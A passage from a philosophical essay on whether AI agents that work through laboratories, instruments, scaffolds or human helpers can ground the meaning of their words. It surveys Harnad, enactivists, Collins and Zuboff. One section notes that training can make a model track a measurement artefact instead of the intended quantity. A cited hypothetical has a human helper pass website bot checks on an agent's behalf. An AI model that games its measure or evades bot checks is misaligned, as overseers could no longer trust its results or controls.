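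Searle's argument is about understanding, while Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the more modest claim that a system's internal states can be about something. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view. They represent edges, although no cell understands anything or knows where its signals come from. If cells can represent things without understanding them, Searle's ignorance inside the room doesn't show that the states he helps to produce are about nothing. Searle would disagree, because he thought any meaning in a computer's symbols was in the minds of its programmers and users, but his thought experiment shows only a lack of understanding.

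### What makes a state about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things.

1. *Information*: the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and the system uses it for that reason.
2. *Selection*: evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped.

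Selection explains how a state can be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Likewise, a cell selected for detecting edges makes a mistake if it fires when there is no edge.

A language model gets its information about the world through text that people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of selection relies mainly on preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Suppose the raters care only about accuracy, and one answer gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C while the other gives 80 °C. Training strengthens the internal states that led to the accurate answer, so those states persist partly because of how water behaves.

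More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can be enough in limited domains. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, developed internal states that encode which player holds each square. When researchers changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the model was using this information to predict moves.

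The selection condition has the odd consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers, but on their account its states would be about nothing, because no past success explains why it has them. If somebody connected this model to the soap factory, it would bring the glycerol to 80 °C as reliably as the trained model. An agent could therefore have effective reference without any internal content.

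The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model content it would otherwise lack, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate, and that quite simple organisms have states about things. If they are right, brief training on laboratory results could give a model new content even if its performance hardly improved.

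### Three agents with a laboratory

#### A fixed model

SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used a language model to break instructions into simple steps, which separate controllers carried out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the steps succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot body added nothing to the model's ability to refer to things. The same reasoning applies to an agent that calls a laboratory through an interface and whose model never changes.

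A model that gains no new ability to refer may still use the ability it already has. Evolution shaped the frog's fly detector long ago, but the detector still works on a fly that hatched this morning. Similarly, if training gave the model states that represent temperatures, a reading of 57.4 °C from the laboratory can put it into one of those states, which then carries information about the liquid. So the fixed model plausibly meets both conditions for temperature and for much else that its training covered.

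Training did not keep any of the model's internal states because they tracked something specific to this laboratory. If one incubator always runs 0.8 °C too warm, the model can work this out from the readings and report it, but only by combining states it already has, much as Harnad's example forms the concept "zebra" by combining "horse" and "stripes".

#### A model that keeps notes

The second agent stores results between runs, as GPT-5 did with its notebook entries in the protein experiment. Whether its notes meet the selection condition depends on how the agent treats them. If the scaffold keeps every note, the notes carry information but fail the condition, because their usefulness isn't why they survived.

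Suppose instead that the scaffold stores a number and adds it to every temperature it sends to the incubator. After each run, the scaffold compares the measured temperature with the one the agent requested. It keeps the number if the error has shrunk and otherwise tries another. After a few weeks the number settles at −0.8. Nobody has written down what the number stands for, but it meets both conditions. It carries information about how far the incubator overshoots, and the scaffold kept it because that information helped reduce the error.

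But the number is in a file, and the model's weights haven't changed. Since the scaffold is part of the agent, the agent has acquired a state about the incubator, but the model hasn't.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that selection might also take place inside a model whose weights stay fixed. In one experiment they cite, researchers tested whether a model could learn the mapping between colour words and numerical colour codes from a few examples. They argue that such examples may favour patterns of activity that suit the task. A file of past runs could have the same effect when the scaffold adds it to the model's input. But these patterns disappear at the end of the run. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a selected state as one that helped the system persist or reproduce, and it is hard to see how a pattern that lasts a few seconds could have such a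 history.

#### A model trained on laboratory results

The third agent's internal states have the best claim to acquiring the content. Its model proposes a recipe, robots mix it, a detector measures the protein yield, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-yield recipes more likely. If an internal state carries information about how magnesium affects the yield, training will tend to preserve that state because it leads to better recipes.

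The nearest existing examples are models such as Google's RT-2, which developers train to turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training plausibly gives the model's states new functions tied to success at physical tasks. Their reasoning doesn't require the moving parts to belong to the model, so a dispenser in somebody else's laboratory can do the same job as a robot arm, as long as the results shape the model's weights.

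Training selects for whatever scores well on the measurement, though. If one of the ingredients itself glows green, the detector will register a high yield, and the model may develop a state that tracks the glow while everyone believes it tracks the protein. Similarly, states trained on rewards from a simulation will track the simulation.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asks how such a model differs from a PID controller, a common industrial controller that calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune it by trying settings and keeping those that work. By the two conditions, these settings seem to represent something about the equipment. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they insist that content doesn't require a mind. But then an agent can pass their test and still have no more of a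 mind than a PID controller.

### Whether the link comes from human raters

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some of a model's internal states over others, but argues that it is the wrong kind of selection. A frog whose eye responds to flies eats better than one whose eye responds to shadows, so flies themselves help determine which detectors survive. In preference tuning, by contrast, a person compares an answer with what they believe, and only a score for the text reaches the model. The model therefore borrows its link to the world from the raters.

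Cojocariu identifies three differences between the frog and the model. The model is trained in text instead of the world, its standard of success comes from other people's contact with things, and it has to be good at producing language, not at staying alive. He doesn't discuss training on instrument readings, which would change some of these differences.

Suppose the protein laboratory trains its model overnight with nobody there. A recipe gets a high score if the contents of its well glow and zero if it makes no protein, however well it is written. Selection now depends on what happens in the wells rather than on anyone's opinion of a text. The score reaches the model only as a number, just as signals from the frog's eye reach its brain only as electrical impulses.

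The standard of success is still partly borrowed, because people decided to reward a high yield and calibrated the detector. But the chemistry determines whether a recipe meets that standard, whereas a rater who checks facts makes that judgment too. Someone who trains a dog to find truffles also chooses what to reward, and we don't conclude that the dog has learned to detect only what the trainer thinks is a truffle.

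The model still differs from an organism in that its survival doesn't depend on the yield. Cojocariu thinks that selection creates content only where mistakes threaten the organism. Applied strictly, this would exclude much of what people learn, such as how to tell two vintages apart, since a wine taster who confuses them comes to no harm. Cojocariu could reply that the taster is a living organism whose senses were already connected to the world. That may be right, but the requirement is then about the learner, and no choice of training signal could satisfy it.

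Cojocariu also distinguishes a causal history from a live connection. The cells in the frog's eye stop firing when the fly leaves, but a model that learned about fire from books does not change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers on Mars whose language model, trained on Earth, keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air. The model would begin to change only after someone trained it on the settlers' writing.

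An agent with instruments would be better off. If the settlers gave the agent a spring scale from Earth and put a kilogram of flour on it, the scale would read 0.38 kg, and the agent would receive this number before any settler had written about gravity. Even a fixed model would benefit, because its state changes with the reading. The agent might still decide that the scale was broken, so a live connection doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation.

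Training on instrument readings therefore answers at least most of the objection that raters supply the link. It doesn't answer Cojocariu's more basic view that grounding is something organisms achieve through encounters they experience and care about. For the same reason, he thinks adding a camera to a language model would not help. He also holds that no test in language could detect what is missing, so better laboratory results would not change his mind.

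### Model, scaffold or whole system

The number in the file raises the question of which part of an agent its content belongs to, which Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. This question comes up more often as engineers move more work out of the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes moving memory, skills and protocols into lasting external structures as the main pattern in agent design.

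#### Otto's notebook and the rented laboratory

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for drawing the boundary widely. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, a twin of Otto who had written "51st Street" by mistake would have a different belief, even if everything inside his skin were the same.

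They don't think this applies to everything a person consults, and a guidebook that Otto used once would not count. They name four features that make the notebook a clear case, but are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table compares the notebook with the file that holds the incubator's correction and with a cloud laboratory.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The correction file | A rented laboratory |
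|---|---|---|---|
| The user rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Yes | Yes, because the scaffold applies the correction to every command | Only if the agent orders a test before each decision |
| It is available without difficulty | Yes | Yes | No, since a plate can take 20 hours and other customers may be waiting |
| The user accepts what it contains automatically | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but a careful agent would not |
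| The user endorsed the information earlier | Yes | Arguably, when the scaffold kept the number | Not if the result is new |

The file does well, but the laboratory has trouble with every feature. Delay is the most obvious problem. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the idea of easy availability into a limit on time. If an agent may spend a share β of its time on looking things up, a step of reasoning takes *r* seconds and one lookup takes *c* seconds, the number of lookups it can afford per step is

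*f* = β / (1 − β) × *r* / *c*.

With β = 0.1 and one-second steps, an agent whose memory is in the same computer process can make about 950 lookups per step. Khan and Lipizzi wrote the formula for stored memories, but we can also apply it to experiments. If a plate takes 20 hours, or 72,000 seconds, the agent can consult one about every 650,000 steps.

Memory speed affects what agents do. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed time budget for checking whether they had already taken an action. With the fast memory, the agents repeated none of 12 actions, and with a delay of 110 milliseconds they repeated 7.2 on average. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have argued that no amount of speed or reliability can show that something is part of a thinking process rather than a source of information for it. Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge this objection and reply that they claim only that the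 memory plays the same role.

Even a faster laboratory would differ from Otto's notebook, because the notebook preserves what he has already learned, while an experiment produces something that nobody knew. In this respect the laboratory is closer to an eye than to a memory. Otto also accepts his notebook's entries automatically, which would be a fault in an agent using a laboratory. The air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine test and the wrongly ranged transmitter at the soap factory both produced results that an agent ought to have questioned. The better an agent is at correcting measurement errors, the less its use of a laboratory resembles Otto's use of his notebook.

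Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might be partly in another person, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. They suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant could hold that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. A technician who has worked with an agent for years, and knows that it always means the beaker and not the water bath, might come close to meeting those conditions, but a laboratory that has never dealt with the agent does not.

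This theory shows how some of a thinker's beliefs could lie outside the body, but it doesn't explain how something without content could get any from outside. Otto already has a mind, and the notebook extends it. If the fixed model had no states about temperature, calling the laboratory part of its mind would not give it any.

#### A navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) starts from the group instead of the individual. He studied navigation on the bridge of a US Navy ship and treated the whole team as a system that thinks and computes. To find the ship's position, the team measured the bearings of at least three landmarks. A navigator set each bearing on a plotting tool and drew a line on the chart to show where the ship could be.

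The three lines normally form a triangle. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins explains that a small triangle means the information is good, while a large one means something has gone wrong in the chain from the landmarks to the chart. For example, a 1° error in the bearing of a lighthouse 3.7 km away moves its line by about 65 metres, which a navigator could not detect from a single bearing.

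The position on the chart meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions if we apply them to the team. It carries information about the ship's location, and navigators have presumably kept the method because it helps ships avoid running aground. A laboratory with its technicians, instruments and procedures should qualify in a similar way, since it was measuring things long before any agent sent it an order.

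Hutchins also argues that cognitive science mistook the abilities of people working with tools and colleagues for properties of something inside each person. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents, by crediting a language model with everything that it and its laboratory achieve together. But it doesn't follow that the parts of such a system have no content of their own, since an individual navigator can also know where the ship is.

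#### Exchanging the parts

We can locate each piece of content by exchanging one part at a time. If a company replaces the agent's model with another maker's and keeps the file, the correction of −0.8 still brings the incubator to the right temperature, so the information about that incubator must be in the file. If the company moves the agent and its file to a different laboratory, the model handles temperatures as well as before, but the correction now causes errors. If a technician moves the probe from the sugar solution to a vessel of oil, the model and the file stay the same, but new readings are about the oil.

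The model can represent temperature in general, and the file represents a fact about one incubator, but only the arrangement of probe and vessel determines which liquid a reading is about. This fits a suggestion in Coelho Mollo and Millière's post that different components might get their content through different histories. Where the content is stored also matters in practice. If the company had trained the model's weights on results from the first incubator, the correction would still be in the model at the new laboratory, and nobody could remove it by deleting a line from a file.

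## Whether the agent still needs bodily contact of its own

An agent doesn't need a body to store what it learns about an incubator in a file or in its model's weights. Many philosophers and scientists think an agent without a body would still lack something important, but they disagree about what. An argument that the agent needs a body for one purpose may not apply to another.

An agent that runs a small syrup kitchen through a technician and a few instruments might need a body for any of three reasons. The first is *meaning*, so that its word "sticky" is about stickiness. The second is *routine competence*, to get each batch to the right temperature and into the right tank. The third is *coping* when something unplanned happens, such as syrup setting hard in a pipe after the technician has gone home.

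Agents already do much routine work without bodies, as the office heating trial and the protein experiment showed. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent needs a body for its words to have meaning and for it to cope with situations that aren't routine.

### Harnad's starter set of words

*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad's December 2025 reply to Floridi and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of grounding a word. In direct grounding, a learner acts on things by trial and error, gets corrective feedback, and learns to detect the features that distinguish one category from another. In indirect grounding, the learner gets a new category from someone's description, provided the description uses words the learner has already grounded. Indirect grounding lets one person borrow from another, a possibility Harnad's 1990 scheme had not spelled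 out, but the borrower must already have some grounding.

A dictionary with four entries illustrates how much the borrower needs.

- *hot*: not cold
- *cold*: not hot
- *lukewarm*: between hot and cold
- *tepid*: lukewarm

Someone who understands "not" and "between", and has learned "hot" by touching things, can work out the other three, but if they have learned none of the four, each definition only leads them to another word they don't understand. To understand a full dictionary, Harnad thinks a learner might need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly, mostly words that children learn early.

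His case against language models then runs as follows.

1. A description can ground a new word only for a learner who has already grounded the words in it.
2. So every learner must ground some words without descriptions.
3. The only way to do this is to sense and act on the things that the words stand for.
4. A language model has no senses or limbs with which to do this.
5. Therefore a language model cannot ground any words, even indirectly, however much it reads.

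On this view, a language model can't borrow grounding. Harnad calls its fluency "cheating" because the model draws on an enormous amount of text written by people who had grounding.

But Harnad also holds that an ungrounded source can teach a grounded learner. If the agent writes that syrup is ready when a cooled drop stretches into a thread between finger and thumb, a new technician can learn to recognise that stage. His argument is therefore about meaning, and gives no reason to expect the agent's orders to fail.

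### Trial and error with rented instruments

Harnad's third premise is about acting on things, but his conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that the learner must act with its own body. An agent that learns through instruments can help distinguish the need to act on things from the need to have a body.

A sugar solution can hold about 67 per cent sugar by weight at 20 °C and about 74 per cent at 60 °C. A 70 per cent syrup therefore flows freely when hot but may form crystals in a cold pipe. Suppose the agent in the syrup kitchen has never read this. For each batch, it gets the sugar concentration and the pipe temperature, then chooses whether to pump the syrup or dilute it first. A pressure sensor shows whether the pipe has blocked, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each run. After a few hundred runs, the agent pumps the batches that will stay liquid and dilutes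 the others.

The agent lacks only a body. It has learned a category by trial and error, with corrective feedback, and does the right thing with the right kind of syrup. Harnad says that once a learner has a category, finding out what other people call it is trivial.

A robot can learn about the objects it handles even if its computer is in the next room and sends commands by radio, and renting the arm would not change what it learned. Harnad would therefore have a weak objection if he pointed out that the pump belongs to somebody else. He could object more strongly that the agent has learned very little. Children's first words include many for people, food and parts of the body, and a syrup kitchen has no instruments for most of these. Harnad's standard is a robot that can do everything an ordinary person can do with words and things. By that standard, a pump and a few sensors provide a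 tiny part of a starter set.

So Harnad's argument supports the claim that the agent needs wide experience of acting on things, which it could in principle get through many different instruments. It doesn't establish that the agent must have a body of its own.

### A living body with something at stake

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from a living being's active engagement with its surroundings, require more than trial and error. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains that many of them start from the way organisms continually produce and maintain themselves. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs food to survive. The kitchen pipes don't matter to the agent in this way, because it would be no worse off if they were blocked.

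Rafiee and Sutton compare AI systems by how they evaluate their own behaviour. A program trained on labelled examples depends on people to tell it whether an answer was right. A control system can measure how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, can also judge a course of action by its later results. For example, the syrup agent could learn that a slow batch today prevents a blocked pipe tomorrow. But someone else still decides what earns a reward, so Rafiee and Sutton conclude that reinforcement learning only partly fits the enactive view.

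They leave to future research whether embodiment requires a robot body or could also mean "a software agent with tools and APIs". Their account suggests that tools can provide action and feedback but can't give the agent a self to maintain, which an ordinary robot also lacks.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, see no reason to think that movement through space is more informative in principle than other kinds of action. They care more about whether a system helps build and maintain itself, at the risk of being destroyed. Engineers can program a phone to send increasingly urgent warnings about its battery, but a phone whose battery runs out works just as well once it is recharged. They think that a program unable to move could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

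If the enactivists are right, giving the agent a robot arm would not help. Their argument supports the view that the agent needs a life, or something like one, and it mainly concerns whether anything can matter to the agent. It has little bearing on routine competence, because the agent can get the syrup into the right tank without caring about it.

Rafiee and Sutton illustrate coping with an example from other enactivists. A system that has only watched traffic lights may correctly predict green, yellow and red, but have no other way to cope when a light breaks. An enactive system could intervene and explore. This is a good objection to a system that only watches, but it is weaker against an agent that can act. The ability to intervene helps with coping, and an agent can borrow it. The syrup agent, for example, could send a pulse of hot water down the pipe and see whether the pressure fell.

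### Defined problems and an open world

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, combines the argument about self-maintenance with one about the kind of world an algorithm inhabits. In what he calls a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, a target and a limited set of steps between them. He thinks algorithms always inhabit small worlds, because people supply their instructions, goals, data formats and connections to sensors and motors. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are not clearly defined. They must work out what is relevant before they can solve a problem.

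Jaeger argues that no algorithm can, in general, identify the relevant features of a problem. To search for them, it would need a defined set of features to search, and defining that set would require already knowing what was relevant. He expects AI to rely on people to mediate its effects on the world for the foreseeable future, so he considers a runaway AI extremely unlikely.

The schema in the protein experiment fits his description of a small world, since it rejected any design that used an ingredient not in stock. But the laboratory's staff also asked GPT-5 to suggest new ingredients, and bought some of them. Information went the other way when the worker who changed the air filter mentioned the damp patch. A person can therefore give an agent a sense of what is relevant, as well as act and observe for it.

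Jaeger would probably accept this, since it makes the agent dependent on people in the way he describes. His claim that the agent's own part is always well defined is less convincing. The message "the pump sounds odd" uses a few characters from a fixed alphabet, but it doesn't define a problem, so the agent has to decide what to ask. In 2023 Jaeger saw very little progress with ambiguity and common sense over the previous 70 years, but language models now routinely handle ambiguous requests.

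The circularity he describes should also be a problem for organisms. He answers that evolution has given even bacteria mechanisms for telling food from poison. Training might give a model comparable mechanisms, unless relevance requires a living being to which things matter. If it does, his objection is the same as the argument about stakes.

Jaeger's argument is strongest when no technician is present. The agent then relies on the sensors that engineers chose to install, and a pressure sensor won't detect a burning smell in the kitchen.

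### A helper who only follows instructions

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as presence in physical space and grounding as a consistent causal tie between symbols and something outside them, which may be digital. By this definition, an agent can ground the word "file" directly, because it can create, rename and delete files itself.

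They treat intelligence as a combination of four abilities and argue that a bodiless agent can have them all.

| Ability | What they think it requires |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Patterns in data, without any grounding |
| Motivation | Something outside the symbols that makes some outcomes better than others |
| Understanding causes | Acting and seeing the results, which an agent can do online |
| Learning from experience | A way to value outcomes and a way to get better ones, as in programs that taught themselves Go |

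Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on these definitions. Someone who considers skilled movement part of intelligence would want a fifth row.

Ma and Narayanan then imagine an agent on the internet whose task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, and compares how much each brings in. A cooperative person transfers money for it and passes the tests that websites use to keep bots out. This person only follows direct instructions, and all the ideas must come from the agent. They argue that an ideal agent of this kind could complete tasks as complex as any the person could manage.

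Their helper acts as the agent's body but adds no judgement, and would never mention a damp patch without being asked. With the blocked syrup pipe, the agent would have to think of asking where the metal turned from warm to cold, whereas someone used to pipes might run a hand along it without thinking. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that an agent doesn't need such intuition for intelligence or for goals in a digital environment. That is reasonable for an agent that sells code, but it leaves open whether an agent that orders physical work could deal with the blocked pipe.

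A small experiment suggests that a model can get some physical intuition from text and images. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had a language model control a wheeled robot with a camera. They report that the model had no earlier experience of a body or of simulated environments. It received one picture at a time and could make the robot advance, reverse or turn. In one run, the robot drove so far forward that its target, a toy penguin, disappeared from the picture. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned the robot that way.

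The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg because it had no touch sensors, a problem that a simple bumper switch might have solved. When the task was to knock the penguin over, two of five trials fully succeeded. In one of these, the robot hit the penguin, backed away to check on camera whether it had fallen, and hit it again. With only five trials, the underlying success rate for touching the penguin could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Still, the model could partly predict what its movements would do before it had ever had a body.

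### How little body a speaker needs

Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1967 that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. The computer scientist Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was blind and in a wheelchair from birth and couldn't do simple tasks, but she had become fluent through long conversations with her carers. Lenat concluded that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too.

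Harry Collins, who had studied the builders of the TEA laser, took Lenat's side in a debate with Dreyfus that began in the early 1990s and lasted until Dreyfus's death in 2017. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) bases his case on what he calls interactional expertise. He argues that someone who talks with specialists for long enough can understand their work, and judge practical questions about it as well as they can, without being able to do it. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and learned enough to pass as one of them in tests. The physicists rely on the same ability, because each practises only one or two of the field's specialities and has to coordinate with people who practise the others.

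Dreyfus denied that anyone could understand a practice without being highly skilled at it. According to Collins, this forced Dreyfus to say that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. Two other critics, Selinger and Mix, argued in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins misunderstood embodiment, and Collins replied in *The trouble with Madeleine* (2004).

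In 2020 Collins revised his view and distinguished three things that "having a body" might mean. He had once claimed that a lion cub brought up among people could in principle learn to talk about chairs, even though its legs are not suited to sitting on them. But cats and dogs grow up in human homes and never learn to speak, so he now thinks that learning to speak requires the right kind of brain.

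| Kind of body | Madeleine | A lion cub brought up by people | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that can do the activities people talk about | Very few | Very few | No |
| One from a species whose brains evolved along with speech | Yes | No | No |
| One with general senses, such as those of movement, gravity and up and down | Yes | Yes | No |

Madeleine therefore had much more of a body than Lenat's argument assumed. Even so, Collins thinks that a machine that mimicked the human brain could learn a society's language by immersion in conversation alone, and that anyone who says the machine also needs general senses still has to show why.

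Language models have since become fluent without any of the three bodies in the table. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 study in which models passed the Turing test, which tests whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation. This is strong evidence that a speaker doesn't need a body to be fluent. It is less clear that models have the practical judgement Collins attributes to interactional experts. For example, the agent that ordered eggs for a café without a stove wrote good messages. Collins thinks people pick up such judgement by talking with specialists for a long time, whereas models learn mostly from written text.

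If an agent could acquire that judgement, it would be well placed to direct routine work. One of Collins's examples is the project manager of a gravitational-wave observatory, who later led the construction of a giant telescope. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, Collins (2016) argues that language is at least as important as bodily practice for understanding the world, and often more so. But like Polanyi, he thinks that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it.

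### From the pulp to the screen

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes operators at pulp mills who had worked on the factory floor, judging the process partly by the feel and smell of the pulp. When the mills installed new computer systems, the operators moved into control rooms, where they lost contact with the pulp and watched numbers and graphics on screens instead.

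The operators lost knowledge they had rarely put into words because they had never had to. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects passages from Zuboff's book in which workers feel that they can no longer see or touch their work. They distrusted the data, and one asked, "What does that number actually mean?" Zuboff adds that after giving the computer a command, they often wondered whether they had done anything at all. These doubts, about what the symbols referred to and about feedback, are also problems for an agent.

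The operators instead had to learn to reason explicitly from the data to the state of the plant, which Zuboff calls intellective skill. Some used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. They also formed mental pictures. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of the book, quotes an engineer who said that operators had to see a dash on the screen and picture a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. Once they knew what the data referred to, many began to use it to find trends and underlying causes that they could not have pointed to on the factory floor.

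Others became too dependent on the screen. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some could no longer recognise a real problem on the floor unless the computer also showed it. For routine work, instruments and reasoning could replace much of what the operators had known by touch, and sometimes improve on it, but operators coped less well when they stopped checking the data against the plant.

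However, these people all had bodily experience to draw on. The experienced operators remembered the pulp and could leave the control room to look at it. Workers who had only ever used the screens would be a better comparison for an agent, but even they would have handled wet paper and heavy buckets. Zuboff gives evidence that people can manage without touching a particular material, but not that someone could manage without ever having touched anything. No study of people could establish that, because even Madeleine had felt the world around her.

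### Working at a distance

Dreyfus also doubted that remote devices could replace being present, in a passage from his book *On the Internet* that *Interaction with the Virtual* reproduces. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he thought that our bodies constantly seek the best grip on things, as when a gallery visitor moves, without thinking, to the distance from which a painting looks clearest. He thought our bodies also keep us ready for whatever else may happen, including danger, and he doubted that sharper pictures, better sound and added touch would give a remote viewer the same readiness.

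An agent can try to get a better view by asking a technician to step back and take another photograph. But if each photograph takes two minutes, ten adjustments take 20 minutes, while a gallery visitor can make them in seconds. The delay hardly matters for a tank of cooling syrup, but it could matter a great deal if the tank were leaking. Downes, a critic of Dreyfus, points out that people who act over the internet can put themselves at real risk. With an agent, though, most of the physical risk falls on other people. The technician watches out for hot syrup because it can scald them, and this also protects the agent's work while the technician is there.

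Surgeons have worked through remote devices for decades. *The Remote Body* (2009) discusses telesurgery and how proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, helps make an action feel like one's own. The surgeon usually moves hand controls at a console, and a robot copies the movements inside the patient. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg this way, while other surgeons stood by the patient in case something went wrong. Many surgical robots have given little or no sense of force, so surgeons learned to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. They could draw on years of feeling tissue with their own hands.

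The teams that drove NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity had never touched Martian soil, but they drove the rovers successfully for years using pictures and instrument readings. When Opportunity sank into a dune in 2005, engineers in California filled a sandbox with a similar material, practised with a test rover, and got Opportunity out after about five weeks. The same approach failed to free Spirit when it got stuck in 2009. An agent could order the same kind of rehearsal, but it would depend on the people who mixed the sand to notice how the wheels sank.

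If every technician left the syrup kitchen, the agent could use a robot to clear the pipe. This is the best practical reason for an agent to have a body, though only as a backup, since another technician would usually do just as well. The robot would also need spare parts and repairs. Enactivists emphasise that organisms do much of their own maintenance, but the robot would keep the agent independent of people only until the robot had a fault it couldn't repair itself.
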